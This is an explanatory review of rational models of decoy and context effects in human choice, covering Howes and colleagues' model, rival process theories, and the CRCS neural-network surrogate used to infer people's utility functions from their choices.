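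The last row shows the compromise effect. An option in the middle on both attributes has an expected value of $0.5 \times \$20 = \$10$, while one that is best on one attribute and worst on the other is worth \$7.50 ($0.75 \times \$10$ or $0.25 \times \$30$). The extreme decoy is worth as much as A, so the theory predicts that people will choose it fairly often but will rarely choose a dominated decoy. Experiments also find that people choose extreme decoys more often than dominated ones.

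The compromise effect is less robust than the attraction effect because it depends more on the environment. If all prizes lie between \$90 and \$110, the prize hardly matters and the best gamble is the one with the highest chance of winning. In that environment, A is worth about \$71 and the middle option \$50, so being in the middle brings no advantage. Howes and colleagues also found in simulations that the strength of the compromise effect varies with the typical size and spread of the prizes.

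Howes and colleagues traced the model's similarity effect to substitution, in which the decoy takes its choices mostly from the option it resembles. If A and B each get half the choices and a near-copy of B joins them, A should keep its half while B and the copy split the rest. Independent noise in the calculations wouldn't produce this pattern by itself, since three options of equal value would get a third each. The ordinal observations link B to its copy. A person who sees that the two are equal on both attributes can infer that they are worth about the same, and in effect chooses between A and the pair. Accordingly, the model predicts a similarity effect when ordinal error is low. It also predicts that people will often choose the decoy, and in an experiment by Jennifer Trueblood they chose it about 20% of the time.

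### Does using comparisons pay?

Howes and colleagues tested whether comparisons help people choose better by simulating three kinds of chooser. One used only calculations, one used only ordinal observations, and one used both. Each faced millions of random sets of three gambles, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and prizes averaging 100 with a standard deviation of 5. A perfect chooser would have earned 75.69 on average.

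With no calculation noise, the calculation-only chooser and the combined chooser both earned this maximum. As the noise grew, both earned less, but the combined chooser's earnings fell more slowly. In another simulation, Howes and colleagues fixed the calculation noise at 30 and varied the ordinal error rate. The combined chooser again earned the most.

The ranking of the three was certain in advance, because someone who makes the best use of two sources of evidence can't do worse on average than with only one of them. The simulation measures the size of the gain, but in an environment that made comparisons especially useful. The prizes were so similar that picking the highest probability would have earned about 75 on average, almost the maximum. Comparisons would be less useful where both attributes vary widely.

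In *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Chen, Chang and Howes repeated the comparison with more varied prizes, modelled on Wedell's gambles. Their simulated choosers learned by trial and error instead of using the optimal rule from the start. The chooser that could both calculate and compare still earned more than the others at every noise level tested.

It is harder to show that people earn more by reversing. Hao and Lewis found a link between target reversals and better choices of gambles, but it did not appear among the students who chose rescue plans. Those students averaged 9.96 when nearly every option except the decoys was worth about 10, so they had almost no room to do better. Neither result is strong evidence about the theory, which Richard Lewis had helped to develop.

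### The fit to Wedell's data

Howes and colleagues fitted the model to choices from the four conditions of Wedell's experiment. They matched the distribution of prizes to Wedell's, assumed that prizes and probabilities were unrelated, and adjusted three parameters. The best fit had a calculation noise of 0.35, an ordinal error rate of 0.1 and a probability exponent $\alpha$ of 1.5. Its predicted rates of target reversals, competitor reversals and decoy choices differed from the observed rates by 1.2 percentage points on average. The simulated choosers picked the decoy 2% of the time.

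An ordinal error rate of 0.1 means that about one comparison in fifteen is wrong, because a random pick from three answers is right a third of the time. The exponent of 1.5 favours likelier gambles. It values the \$12 gamble at about 9.1 and the \$15 gamble at about 8.2, although both are worth about \$10 on average. This matches the participants' overall preference for the likelier gamble.

The model reproduced the attraction effect for the R, F and RF decoys and the lack of an effect for R-prime. Adjusting three parameters doesn't guarantee this pattern. In simulations without calculation noise, the model predicted no reversals. Reversals increased with calculation noise and decreased with ordinal error.

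In a tougher test, Howes and colleagues adjusted the same three numbers to match only the competitor reversals, in which someone switched away from the gamble the decoy favours. They then used the model to predict the target reversals. It correctly predicted which decoys would have an effect, but overestimated the size of the effects. People seem to gain less from the comparisons than an ideal chooser would, perhaps because they ignore some of them or because their errors in comparing and calculating are related. The model's close fit to the full data is therefore partly due to the target reversals being included in the fitting.

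### Time pressure

According to Howes and colleagues, several studies have found that context effects shrink when people have to hurry. In one of them, Jonathan Pettibone gave people two, four, six or eight seconds to look at three options before choosing. With less time, people chose the target less often, and the competitor and the decoy more often. This counts against the idea that context effects are careless mistakes, since hurrying should make careless mistakes more common.

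Howes and colleagues explain the result by assuming that time pressure makes ordinal observations less accurate. In the model, ordinal errors weaken the attraction and compromise effects and lead people to choose the decoy more often, as Pettibone observed. The model fitted these data closely with a calculation noise of 0.5. It did less well on the similarity effect in experiments by Trueblood, Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote, which used quite different tasks, including judging criminal suspects and comparing sizes. It correctly predicted that time pressure would weaken the effect, but not by how much.

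The explanation depends on whether time pressure makes people's calculations or their comparisons noisier. If only the calculations became noisier, the model would predict larger context effects. Howes and colleagues chose the assumption that fits the data, but they had no separate measurement to support it.

Chen and colleagues offer a less arbitrary account, in which a person decides step by step whether to calculate an option's value, compare two options on an attribute, or stop and choose. Choosing the best option earns a reward, choosing any other brings a penalty, and each calculation or comparison brings a small penalty too. A reinforcement learning program, which learns from the rewards that follow its actions, finds a good way to balance accuracy against the penalties for gathering information. When these penalties are larger, the program gathers less information and the attraction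 effect shrinks. If haste increases them, the theory predicts weaker effects without assuming that haste affects comparisons in particular.

The step-by-step version also predicts the order in which people should gather information. The trained program almost always began by calculating the value of all three gambles. It then used comparisons mainly to decide between options of similar value. On random choice sets, its next step was to choose an option in 55% of runs and to compare attributes in about 20%, but when the set contained a decoy and two options of equal value, it compared prizes in 92% of runs.

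This prediction may be wrong about people. Takao Noguchi and Neil Stewart tracked people's eyes during similar choices and found that they looked back and forth between two options more often than they took in everything about one option. This suggests people compare from the beginning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with researchers who hold that people prefer comparing to calculating.

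### What people expect from the world

The theory treats people as rational relative to the options they expect to meet, so its predictions can change with the environment. The most important feature of the environment is how the attributes are related. Outside the laboratory, larger prizes usually come with lower probabilities, and better products usually cost more. Howes and colleagues varied the correlation between prize and probability and found that it had little influence on reversals until it fell below about −0.9. Below that, the predicted effect shrank quickly, and at −1 it changed sign. At −1 all options have the same expected value, so dominance doesn't indicate which one is better.

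The threshold of −0.9 matters in practice because Wedell's gambles come close to it. He gave the main gambles nearly equal expected values, so a higher probability always came with a smaller prize. In the list of his gambles that Hao and Lewis reproduce, the correlation between probability and prize is about −0.96 for the main gambles and about −0.92 with the decoys included. Howes and colleagues used a correlation of zero when they fitted the model. If the participants had fully adjusted their expectations to these gambles, the model would have predicted weaker effects than this fit suggests.

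A plausible explanation is that people bring their expectations from everyday life and don't replace them after a few dozen questions. Nobody has measured those expectations separately, so they remain an assumption. A reward learner that uses this choice model also has to specify what kinds of hotels, cars or flats a person expects to see, and a poor guess will distort the predicted effect of a decoy.

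### Phantom decoys

The theory conflicts most directly with data on phantom decoys, which are attractive options that people see but can't choose. Suppose a phantom is better than option T and has not been compared with option C. Three of the six possible rankings put the phantom above T, and T ranks above C in only one of those three. The probability that T is better than C falls from one half to one third, so the theory predicts that people will choose T less often.

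Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer found this in an experiment with gambles. People saw three gambles for eight seconds, then one (the phantom) disappeared, and they had two seconds to choose between the other two. They were less likely to choose the gamble that the phantom had dominated. But when Pettibone and Wedell used consumer products such as computers, the phantom tended to make people choose the dominated product more often. The increase was significant for four out of five phantom positions in one experiment and two out of five in another.

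Pettibone and Wedell divided the 262 participants in their second experiment into groups by the size of the phantom's effect. Of these, 79 showed the increase in all five conditions, 156 showed little or no consistent effect, and 27 showed the decrease that the model predicts. Howes and colleagues point to these differences and suggest that at least the last group chose rationally. This is weak support for the model, because sorting people by the size of an effect will usually produce a group at each extreme, even if the differences between them are mostly noise, and far more people showed the opposite effect.

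In a further experiment by Daniele Scarpi and Gabriele Pizzi, the best option was unavailable. Its presence made people more likely to choose the option it dominated when they knew this beforehand, but less likely when they found out only after trying to choose the best option. The model makes the same prediction for both cases because the attributes were the same. Howes and colleagues concede that it has no straightforward way to produce the difference and that future work will have to address this.

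### Can a rational model be fitted to anything?

The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis object more broadly to theories of this kind, which they call "Bayesian just-so stories". A theorist who is free to choose a person's goals, expectations and mental limits can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The model of Howes and colleagues involves several such choices, including the environment, the tolerances and the two kinds of noise. The fitted values also change between experiments. For instance, Chen and colleagues used a calculation noise of 4 to match Trueblood's data on criminal suspects, but 0.5 for Wedell's gambles.

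Howes and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. The attraction effect appears whenever calculations are noisy, comparisons add some independent information, and the attributes are not almost perfectly opposed, so it does not depend on carefully chosen numbers. The same assumptions also produce the compromise and similarity effects, and Chen and colleagues obtained all three effects with the same settings. Nor can the theory explain every result. It passed a test it could have failed, on Wedell's control decoy, but it failed on phantom decoys, at least for most people. The objection is stronger against the predicted sizes of the effects, which depend on the fitted numbers, and against the explanation of time pressure.

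The objection matters less for reward learning than for psychology. A learner can estimate the noise levels and utility weights together from a person's choices, then test the fitted model on choices it has not used, as De Peuter and colleagues did. A model flexible enough to fit anything would tend to predict those new choices badly.

Howes and colleagues also make the stronger claim that context effects are evidence that people maximise value, but their simulations don't establish this. The simulations show that a value-maximiser with noisy perception would be influenced by decoys, but so would many other kinds of chooser. Howes and colleagues note that any rough method of combining calculations with comparisons should produce the same reversals and also improve decisions. This helps explain why researchers have found decoy effects in honeybees, hummingbirds and even slime moulds, which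 presumably don't do Bayesian calculations. A reversal is therefore weak evidence of how close a person comes to the best possible choice.

### Rival explanations

Most earlier theories describe the steps by which people reach a choice, but not whether those steps are sensible. In decision field theory, a person's attention shifts between attributes while a preference for each option builds up. Options also suppress each other, more strongly the more similar they are. A dominated decoy ends up with a negative preference, so it boosts the other options instead of suppressing them. The target gains the most because it is most similar to the decoy.

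In the leaky competing accumulator model, people compare each option with all the others and weigh disadvantages more heavily than advantages. On its weaker attribute, the competitor is much worse than both the target and the decoy. The target is much worse than only one option, the competitor, so people favour the target. The psychologists Marius Usher, Anat Elhalal and James McClelland applied this model to context effects and concluded that the effects reveal a limit to human rationality.

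The multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator treats a choice as a race in which the first option to reach a threshold wins. An option's speed depends on how it compares with the others, and the model assumes that people pay more attention to differences between options that are close together. It has a formula for the probability of each choice, which makes it much easier to fit to data than decision field theory or the leaky competing accumulator. When Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote introduced it in 2014, researchers had mostly judged those two models by whether they produced the right pattern, because the models were slow to simulate.

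In decision by sampling, which Noguchi and Stewart developed further, people repeatedly compare pairs of options on single attributes and count the wins, without calculating values. Farmer and colleagues explain how this produces the attraction effect. The target beats the decoy on both attributes, while the competitor wins on one and loses on the other against the decoy. The model of Howes and colleagues, by contrast, uses comparisons to correct a calculation of value.

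These theories can be compatible with the rational one. Howes and colleagues suggest that the processes they describe may be how brains approximate the best use of noisy information. Cao and Tsetsos found some support for this idea in a related theory called selective integration, in which people give less weight to an option's attribute when it is worse than the other option's. Participants whose choices were noisier did this more strongly, and they seemed to have the most to gain from it because it makes decisions more robust to noise.

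In *Efficiently irrational* (2022), Glimcher also starts from rationality, but he tries to explain why there is as much noise as there is, whereas Howes and colleagues take the noise as given and ask how best to cope with it. Glimcher argues that precise neural signals require energy, and that evolution has balanced this energy use against the benefit of more consistent choices. An efficient way to save energy is divisive normalisation, in which the brain scales the signal for each option's value by the values of the other options. This is how the other options come to influence the choice.

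Rigoli, Friston and colleagues, in *A Bayesian model of context-sensitive value attribution*, propose that people value a reward by how far it exceeds what they expected. If $R$ is the reward, $\mu_C$ the average reward expected in that setting, and $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ the uncertainty about the setting and the reward, its subjective value is

$$V(R) = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_R^2}\,(R - \mu_C).$$

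A person therefore finds the same meal more attractive in a restaurant where they expect bad food. The theory covers rewards with a single attribute and settings that people know about before they see their options. It doesn't address decoys, which appear alongside the other options and work through trade-offs between attributes.

Some explanations refer to the chooser's beliefs about the market or the future. Pradeep Shenoy and Angela Yu suggest that shoppers use the available products to judge the fair trade-off between price and quality, and that a decoy shifts this judgement. John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston show that an animal may do best to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives if its current options might be available again later, because a third option then changes what the animal can expect in the future.

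Many of these theories predict the same three effects, so observing the effects isn't enough to tell which theory is right. For reward learning, the model of Howes and colleagues has the advantage of separating a stable utility function from the noise and comparisons that influence a choice. A learner can therefore use the model to test which utility function best explains a person's choices. But some of its rivals might work as well, and the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator would be easier to compute. De Peuter and colleagues compared the rational model only with the Bradley-Terry model and two of its variants. Their results can show whether modelling context effects in this way improves on the standard approach, but not whether any improvement comes from the assumption of rationality.

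## Making the model usable: two neural networks in place of two integrals

To work out what someone values, a learner needs the probability of every recorded choice under many candidate sets of utility weights. The model of Howes and colleagues has no formula for that probability, so they estimated it by simulation. This worked for Wedell's gambles with a known utility function, but it is far too slow for a learner that has to try thousands of candidates. De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks to approximate the slow calculations. The second, which they named the Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate (CRCS), outputs the choice probabilities directly.

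### What the chooser knows and what the observer knows

In the model, people estimate what each option is worth from a noisy calculation of its utility, $\tilde u$, and noisy comparisons of attributes, $\tilde o$. Howes and colleagues computed this estimate for gambles, whose utility is a fixed function of probability and prize. A reward learner doesn't know the utility function in advance, so De Peuter and colleagues replaced the fixed function with a family of functions $f_w$ and assumed that each person knows their own weights $w$. The model's other unknowns, grouped as $\theta$, are the calculation noise $\sigma_{\text{calc}}$, the ordinal error rate $\varepsilon$, and a tolerance $\tau_k$ for each attribute.

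For a person with weights $w$, the probability that the options have utilities $u$, given the perceptions, is

$$p(u \mid \tilde u, \tilde o, w, \theta) \;\propto\; p(\tilde u \mid u, \theta)\int p(\tilde o \mid x, \theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\,p(u_i \mid x_i, w)\,dx .$$

The integral covers every choice set $x$ the person might be facing, and weights each set by how common its options are, $p(x_i)$, and how likely they are to produce the comparisons the person made. The factor $p(u_i \mid x_i, w)$ keeps only options worth $u_i$. The person averages the utilities over this distribution and picks the option with the highest average.

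An outside observer, such as a booking site, has different information. It has the exact prices and ratings on the screen and the person's choice, but no record of how the person perceived them. To find the probability of a choice, it has to average over all the perceptions that the options could have caused:

$$p(y \mid x, w, \theta) = \int\!\!\int p(y \mid \tilde o, \tilde u, w, \theta)\; p(\tilde o \mid x, \theta)\; p(\tilde u \mid x, w, \theta)\; d\tilde o\, d\tilde u .$$

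The first factor is 1 if a person with those perceptions would choose $y$, and 0 otherwise. The double integral is therefore the share of perceptions that lead to $y$. If we simulate 1,000 perceptions of the same three hotels and the person would choose the first hotel in 620 of them, its choice probability is about 0.62. But to find all 1,000 choices, we have to solve the person's own integral 1,000 times.

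With this likelihood, the learner can apply Bayes' rule as with any other choice model, inferring the noise parameters $\theta$ along with the weights.

### The cost of simulating everything

Howes and colleagues handled the person's integral with a large table. Three gambles with two attributes give six comparisons, each with three possible answers, so there are $3^6 = 729$ patterns of ordinal observations. They sorted each of the three calculated utilities into 120 bins, which gives $120^3 = 1{,}728{,}000$ combinations. The table therefore has 1,259,712,000 cells, and each needs an expected value for all three gambles. They estimated these values from 1 billion to 50 billion simulated choice sets, an average of 0.8 to 40 per cell, although common cells receive far more and many unlikely ones probably stay empty.

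They then simulated a million perceptions of each choice set they wanted to predict, looked up each one in the table, and counted the choices.

A table is valid for only one utility function, one set of noise levels and one environment. A learner that has 1,000 recorded choices and tries 1,000 settings of $w$ and $\theta$ would need 1,000 tables, or at least a trillion simulated choice sets, and then another trillion simulated perceptions to get the choice probabilities. For larger problems, even one table is infeasible. One of the datasets that De Peuter and colleagues use has questions with six cars and 21 attributes, which makes 315 comparisons and about $10^{150}$ possible patterns of answers.

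Simulated probabilities also make it hard to search for better weights. If no simulated person picks an option, its estimated probability is zero, so a single recorded choice of that option would rule out the weights. Because each simulated person either picks an option or doesn't, a tiny change in the weights usually changes no simulated choices, so the learner has no slope to follow towards a better fit.

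Researchers had met this problem before with other models based on computational rationality. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2016) inferred properties of people's vision and memory from how long they took to click items in a menu. For each candidate setting of these properties, a reinforcement learning program had to practice searching the menu for 20 million rounds to learn the best strategy before it could produce predictions. One simulation took several hours, so the researchers ran only a limited number. They measured how far each simulation was from the real click times and used a statistical model to guess which setting to try next. This made inference possible, but fitting the model to another person required a new search.

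An alternative is amortised inference, in which researchers run many simulations once, train a neural network on them, and reuse the network for every new dataset. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger et al., 2026) distinguishes two main kinds. The network either takes the data and outputs a probability distribution over the parameters, or takes the parameters and outputs the probability of the data. CRCS belongs to the second kind.

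### Training the two networks

The first network, $\hat u(\tilde u, \tilde o, w, \theta)$, replaces the person's integral and predicts the expected utility of every option from the perceptions. The second, $\hat q(y \mid x, w, \theta)$, replaces the observer's integral and predicts the choice from the options themselves. The training needs no human choices:

1. Draw utility weights $w$, noise parameters $\theta$ and a choice set $x$ from their priors.
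2. Compute the true utility of each option, $u_i = f_w(x_i)$.
3. Simulate one person's perceptions. Add random noise to each utility to get $\tilde u$. Compare each attribute of each pair of options to get $\tilde o$, using a random answer instead of the correct one with probability $\varepsilon$.
4. Give $\hat u$ the perceptions, $w$ and $\theta$, and adjust it to reduce the squared difference between its output and the true utilities.
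5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, then stop changing $\hat u$.
6. Simulate new perceptions as in steps 1 to 3. Apply $\hat u$ to them, and record the option with the highest predicted utility as the simulated choice.
7. Give $\hat q$ the options, $w$ and $\theta$, but not the perceptions. Adjust it to increase the probability it assigns to the simulated choice, and repeat.

Suppose step 1 produces a traveller who gives price a weight of −0.6 and rating a weight of 0.8, with both attributes measured in standard deviations from the average hotel. Hotel A is cheap with an average rating, at (−1, 0), and hotel B is expensive and well rated, at (1, 1.5). Both have a utility of 0.6. Hotel C, at (1.2, 1.2), has a utility of 0.24 and is a decoy for B, because it costs more and has a lower rating. The traveller's noisy calculations might come out as 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, which favours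 A. But if the traveller also notices that B is better than C on both attributes, a well-trained first network may give B a slightly higher value than A, so the simulated traveller chooses B. The second network learns to predict this choice from only the three hotels, the weights and the noise parameters.

### Why this gives expected values and probabilities

It may seem odd that the first network should learn expected values when its training examples contain only the true utilities of particular options. The reason lies in the squared error. In De Peuter and colleagues' notation the first network minimises

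$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}}(\hat u) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat u(\tilde u, \tilde o, w, \theta) - u \big\rVert^2 .$$

Fix one combination of perceptions and parameters, and call it $z$. Many different choice sets could have produced $z$, so the true utility $u_i$ varies from one training example to the next, but the network has to give the same output $a$ each time. Its average squared error is

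$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-u_i)^2 \mid z\big] = \big(a-\mathbb{E}[u_i \mid z]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(u_i \mid z).$$

The second term does not depend on $a$. The first is zero only when $a$ equals the expected utility, so the expected utility is the best possible output. If half the options that lead to $z$ are worth 8 and half are worth 12, the best output is 10. Howes and colleagues' table contains the same averages, computed separately for each cell. The network instead fits one smooth function to all the examples, so examples with similar perceptions affect each other's predictions.

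The second network minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the simulated choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pol}}(\hat q) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\ln \hat q\big(\arg\max_{x_i}\,\hat u_i(\tilde u, \tilde o, w, \theta)\;\big|\;x, w, \theta\big)\Big].$$

Suppose that for a given choice set and given parameters, simulated people choose option $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the network outputs $q_i$. The average loss then splits into two parts:

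$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The network can change only the last sum, which is never negative and equals zero only when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the true choice probabilities, even though each training example contains only one perception and one choice. The averaging over perceptions happens during training, so the learner no longer has to do it.

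Both arguments describe the best possible network, which trained networks only approximate. The second network learns to predict a simulated person who uses the first network's estimates, so training the second for longer cannot correct an error in the first. A small error in an expected utility changes the simulated choice only when two options are nearly tied, but those are the choices that decoys influence most.

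### The networks themselves

The two networks have nearly the same structure. In each, a three-layer module turns the utility weights and noise parameters into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A four-layer main module takes the perceptions in the first network and the options in the second. It combines this input with the embedding at its second and third layers. The second network then converts its outputs into logarithms of probabilities that sum to one.

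These networks are small by current standards. By a rough count from the published layer sizes, the first network for the gamble task has about 200,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 1.26 billion cells in the table.

Because the weights are an input, one pair of networks can work for people with different tastes. The learner can also account for people who disagree about which option is the decoy. An ordinal observation records only that one hotel has a higher price than another, and the weights determine whether that counts for or against the more expensive hotel.

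The number of options, however, is built into the network's structure. A network for three hotels cannot handle two or four, and a new task with other attributes also needs new networks. De Peuter and colleagues chose the layer sizes and training settings separately for each task by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the lowest loss. The table shows four of their tasks. They trained the networks on a laptop, except for the voting districts task, which they ran on a computing cluster.

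| Task | Options per question | Source of the training choice sets | Training, first network | Training, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 200 hotels from a booking site | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Voting districts | 2 | 21,778 districts | 15 hours | 29 hours |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 6 | Questions in the human dataset | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Rental properties | 3 | A constructed distribution | 1 hour | 1 hour |

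### What the training examples have to cover

De Peuter and colleagues had to choose priors for the utility weights, the noise parameters and the choice sets. They describe the prior over choice sets, $p(x)$, as by far the most important for successful training. It should resemble the questions that people will actually answer, but they consider it even more important that it covers the whole space of possible choice sets. The first network doesn't receive the options, and in effect has to infer them from noisy perceptions. When the noise is large, even an ordinary set of hotels can produce unusual perceptions. The network can infer the options well only if its training included every kind of choice set that could have caused the perceptions it receives.

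Getting enough coverage was easy for some tasks. The 200 hotels make about 1.3 million sets of three, and the voting districts make about 237 million pairs. Each rental property has two strongly correlated attributes, its rent and the participant's own valuation of it. De Peuter and colleagues imitated this correlation with a bell-shaped distribution and mixed in a uniform distribution so that unusual properties would also appear.

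De Peuter and colleagues didn't have enough information to generate realistic new sets of cars, because the cars' attributes depended partly on the participant (the price, for example, was relative to the participant's income). They therefore trained the networks only on the sets in the human dataset, and suspect that this is why CRCS later predicted choices of cars poorly.

The prior $p(x)$ determines which examples the network receives and also represents what the simulated person expects to encounter. Mixing in uniformly distributed properties therefore makes the simulated person believe that unusual properties are more common than they are. This may matter little here, since Howes and colleagues found that decoy effects hardly changed with the correlation between attributes unless the correlation was extreme. But De Peuter and colleagues do not report testing how much the mixture affects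 the predictions.

The prior over utility weights is simpler. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the overall scale of the utilities cannot be inferred from choices, because doubling all the weights and the calculation noise changes no choices. For their linear utility functions, De Peuter and colleagues therefore considered only weight vectors of length 1, all equally likely, such as the traveller's (−0.6, 0.8). With two attributes, this leaves a single unknown, the vector's direction. The prior allows both negative and positive weights, so the learner must infer from the choices that people prefer lower prices.

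The noise parameters have broad priors based on the values Howes and colleagues reported for gambles, rescaled for each task. The ordinal error rate has a prior mean of 0.25. For hotels, the price tolerance ranges from 0 to 100 per night, which covers both people who notice every difference and people who ignore quite large ones.

The range of training values matters for these parameters too, because a network's output can be unreliable outside that range. For voting districts, nearly all the training values of the calculation noise were below 6. When De Peuter and colleagues later compared inferred utilities with independent rankings of districts, they used a prior that kept this noise very close to 25, and they do not mention training new networks. If they reused the original ones, the predictions for that comparison were extrapolations.

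### Fitting weights to recorded choices

Once training is complete, the learner keeps the networks fixed and searches for the weights and noise parameters that best explain the recorded choices. It needs only the second network for this. It minimises

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{m} \ln \hat q\big(y^{(l)} \mid x^{(l)}, w, \theta\big)$$

by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that most improves the fit. The output of the second network varies smoothly with $w$ and $\theta$, so the learner can calculate this direction.

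The Bradley-Terry model with a linear utility function has a single best fit, and gradient descent reliably finds it. CRCS can have several local optima, where every small change makes the fit worse although a better fit exists elsewhere. This is probably because different combinations of weights, noise and tolerances can explain many of the same choices. De Peuter and colleagues therefore ran the search up to 50 times from different starting points and kept the result that best predicted choices they had set aside from the training data.

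They also measured how much the results vary from one search to the next. Across 20 searches on each of four datasets, the average negative log-likelihood per choice on separate test data had a standard deviation between 0.007 and 0.032 for CRCS, and at most 0.00003 for the Bradley-Terry model. The two models' average scores differed by at most 0.045 on any dataset, so one unlucky search could change which model seems better.

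Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, solved a similar problem with only one network. They studied tasks with continuous responses, such as reproducing a distance, in which people have uncertain perceptions, imprecise movements and some cost for errors. Their network outputs the best action for someone with given perceptions and parameters, which is also the purpose of the first network of De Peuter and colleagues. They trained it to minimize the cost of its actions, without computing correct answers in advance. Training took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 samples of a person's parameters from 60 trials took 10 seconds.

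They did not need a second network because a small change in a person's parameters produces a small change in a continuous action, which gives the learner a gradient. A choice among three hotels instead jumps from one hotel to another as the parameters change, so De Peuter and colleagues use a second network to turn these jumps into probabilities that change gradually.

### Does the surrogate match the original model?

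De Peuter and colleagues checked their networks against Howes and colleagues' original simulation on choices among three gambles. The first network ranked the three expected utilities in the same order as the simulation in 92.3% of cases, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. Random rankings would agree in one case out of six.

The two methods must pick the same best gamble at least as often as they agree on the whole ranking, because some disagreements affect only second and third place. The original values are also approximate because they come from a finite number of simulations, and errors in them may explain some of the disagreements. The figure doesn't show whether the remaining 7.7% are mostly near-ties, which would make little difference to a person, or include serious mistakes.

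They tested whether the second network reproduces the attraction effect with RF decoys, measured as the rate of target reversals minus the rate of competitor reversals. They trained ten networks from different random starting points and varied the calculation noise. For noise above zero, the networks covered the same range of values as the original model, but their reversal rates changed less with the noise than the original model's.

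A learner that fits the noise to people's choices can partly compensate for this by fitting a different noise level. Its predictions may then be good even though its noise estimate is wrong, so we shouldn't treat that estimate as a measure of how precisely someone calculates. The compensation may be incomplete, because calculation noise affects both how consistent people are overall and how strongly decoys influence them. A noise level that gives the right decoy effect could give the wrong consistency, and the learner might then adjust the utility weights to make up the difference.

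The check covers one task and, for choices, one type of decoy. It does not include Wedell's control decoy, which should have no effect, or the compromise and similarity effects. There is no comparable check for hotels, districts or cars. This is understandable for cars, where a table is infeasible, but the smaller tasks could be simulated directly with a few fixed settings of the weights.

Huch and Keane (2026), in *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks*, also trained a network to output choice probabilities, but for random utility models with correlated errors. They proved that estimates from the network have the same large-sample properties as exact maximum-likelihood estimates if the average error in the log-likelihood per choice shrinks faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of choices, so that the total error over all the choices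 approaches zero.

This is demanding because the network's systematic errors add up across choices. Suppose they favour the wrong weights over the right ones by 0.001 in log probability per choice. Over 100 choices this adds up to 0.1, which is harmless. Over 10,000 choices it adds up to 10, which inflates the odds of the wrong weights against the right ones by a factor of about 22,000. More human data reduces the effect of chance but not of systematic errors, so a surrogate that is accurate enough for a short questionnaire may not be accurate enough for a large dataset.

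Huch and Keane also structured their network so that reordering the options only reorders the probabilities, and rescaling all the utilities along with their errors changes nothing. De Peuter and colleagues' networks take the options in a fixed order and have to learn from examples that the order is irrelevant. Huch and Keane trained their network to match the derivatives of the log-probabilities as well as their values, which makes gradient-based fitting more reliable. CRCS could use the same treatment of order and perhaps the training on derivatives. But Huch and Keane's network could not replace CRCS, because random utility models obey regularity, which means a decoy cannot raise the target's share.

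### Newer methods for fitting cognitive models

Since De Peuter and colleagues published CRCS, much of the work on amortised inference in psychology has gone into avoiding retraining. *Divide-and-Conquer* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a network trained for one experimental design doesn't work for another. It studies the drift diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The method splits a dataset into pieces with a common structure, applies one network to each piece, and combines the results.

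CRCS already has part of this advantage. Its likelihood multiplies the probabilities of separate choices, so the same network works for ten recorded choices or ten thousand. Splitting doesn't help with larger choice sets, because dividing a question about four hotels into pairs would remove the context that the model is meant to capture.

Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, went much further with CogFormerV2, a network that can fit more than 14.6 billion versions of three families of decision models after being trained once, in about a day on a single graphics processor. The versions differ in which parameters the researcher estimates and which experimental conditions affect them. In tests on the drift diffusion model, the network's typical error in recovering parameters was 0.054 on a normalised scale, higher than the 0.046 for networks dedicated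 to one version. After training on 12.8 million further simulations, about 7% of the original number, it could also fit a fourth family, though less accurately than dedicated networks.

These models explain how quickly and accurately people respond, but they do not derive choices from a utility function over attributes. CogFormerV2 therefore cannot replace CRCS, but it suggests that a single network could handle choice sets that differ in size and attributes. A reward learner could then use that network for a new product category without hours of training.

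*More Than Irrational* (2025) describes a method for inferring a person's cognitive limits as they act. Its user models assume that people act optimally given beliefs that are biased, for example by forgetting part of what they have seen. The method keeps many guesses about the person's memory and current beliefs, and gives more weight to those that fit each new action. In simulated navigation tasks, it recovered the strength of memory decay from fewer than 100 steps. The method suits sequences of actions, where a person's beliefs carry over from one step to the next. In the choice model behind CRCS, each question produces new perceptions, so there is no such history to track.

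### The network, the theory and the person

A CRCS learner uses the network in place of the cognitive model and the cognitive model in place of the person. An error in either substitution can distort the inferred utility function. Huang and colleagues call similar problems the amortisation gap (the accuracy lost by using one network for many models) and the theory gap (the difference between fitting a model correctly and having a correct model).

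In the choice between Paris and London, suppose the decoy, the London trip without coffee, influences people less than the theory predicts, as happened with the decoys in one of Howes and colleagues' fits to Wedell's data. Even with a perfect network, a learner would then attribute too much of London's popularity to the decoy and overestimate how much people prefer Paris. It would make the same mistake if the theory were right but the network exaggerated the decoy's effect. We couldn't tell from the choices alone whether the theory or the network was wrong.

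However, the two kinds of error have different remedies. More simulations or a better network can reduce the first kind, and researchers can measure it without human participants by comparing the network with the original model. To address the second kind, they need data from people. If researchers use CRCS both to simulate choices and to recover the weights from them, they test the search procedure, but an error in the network affects both steps and goes unnoticed.

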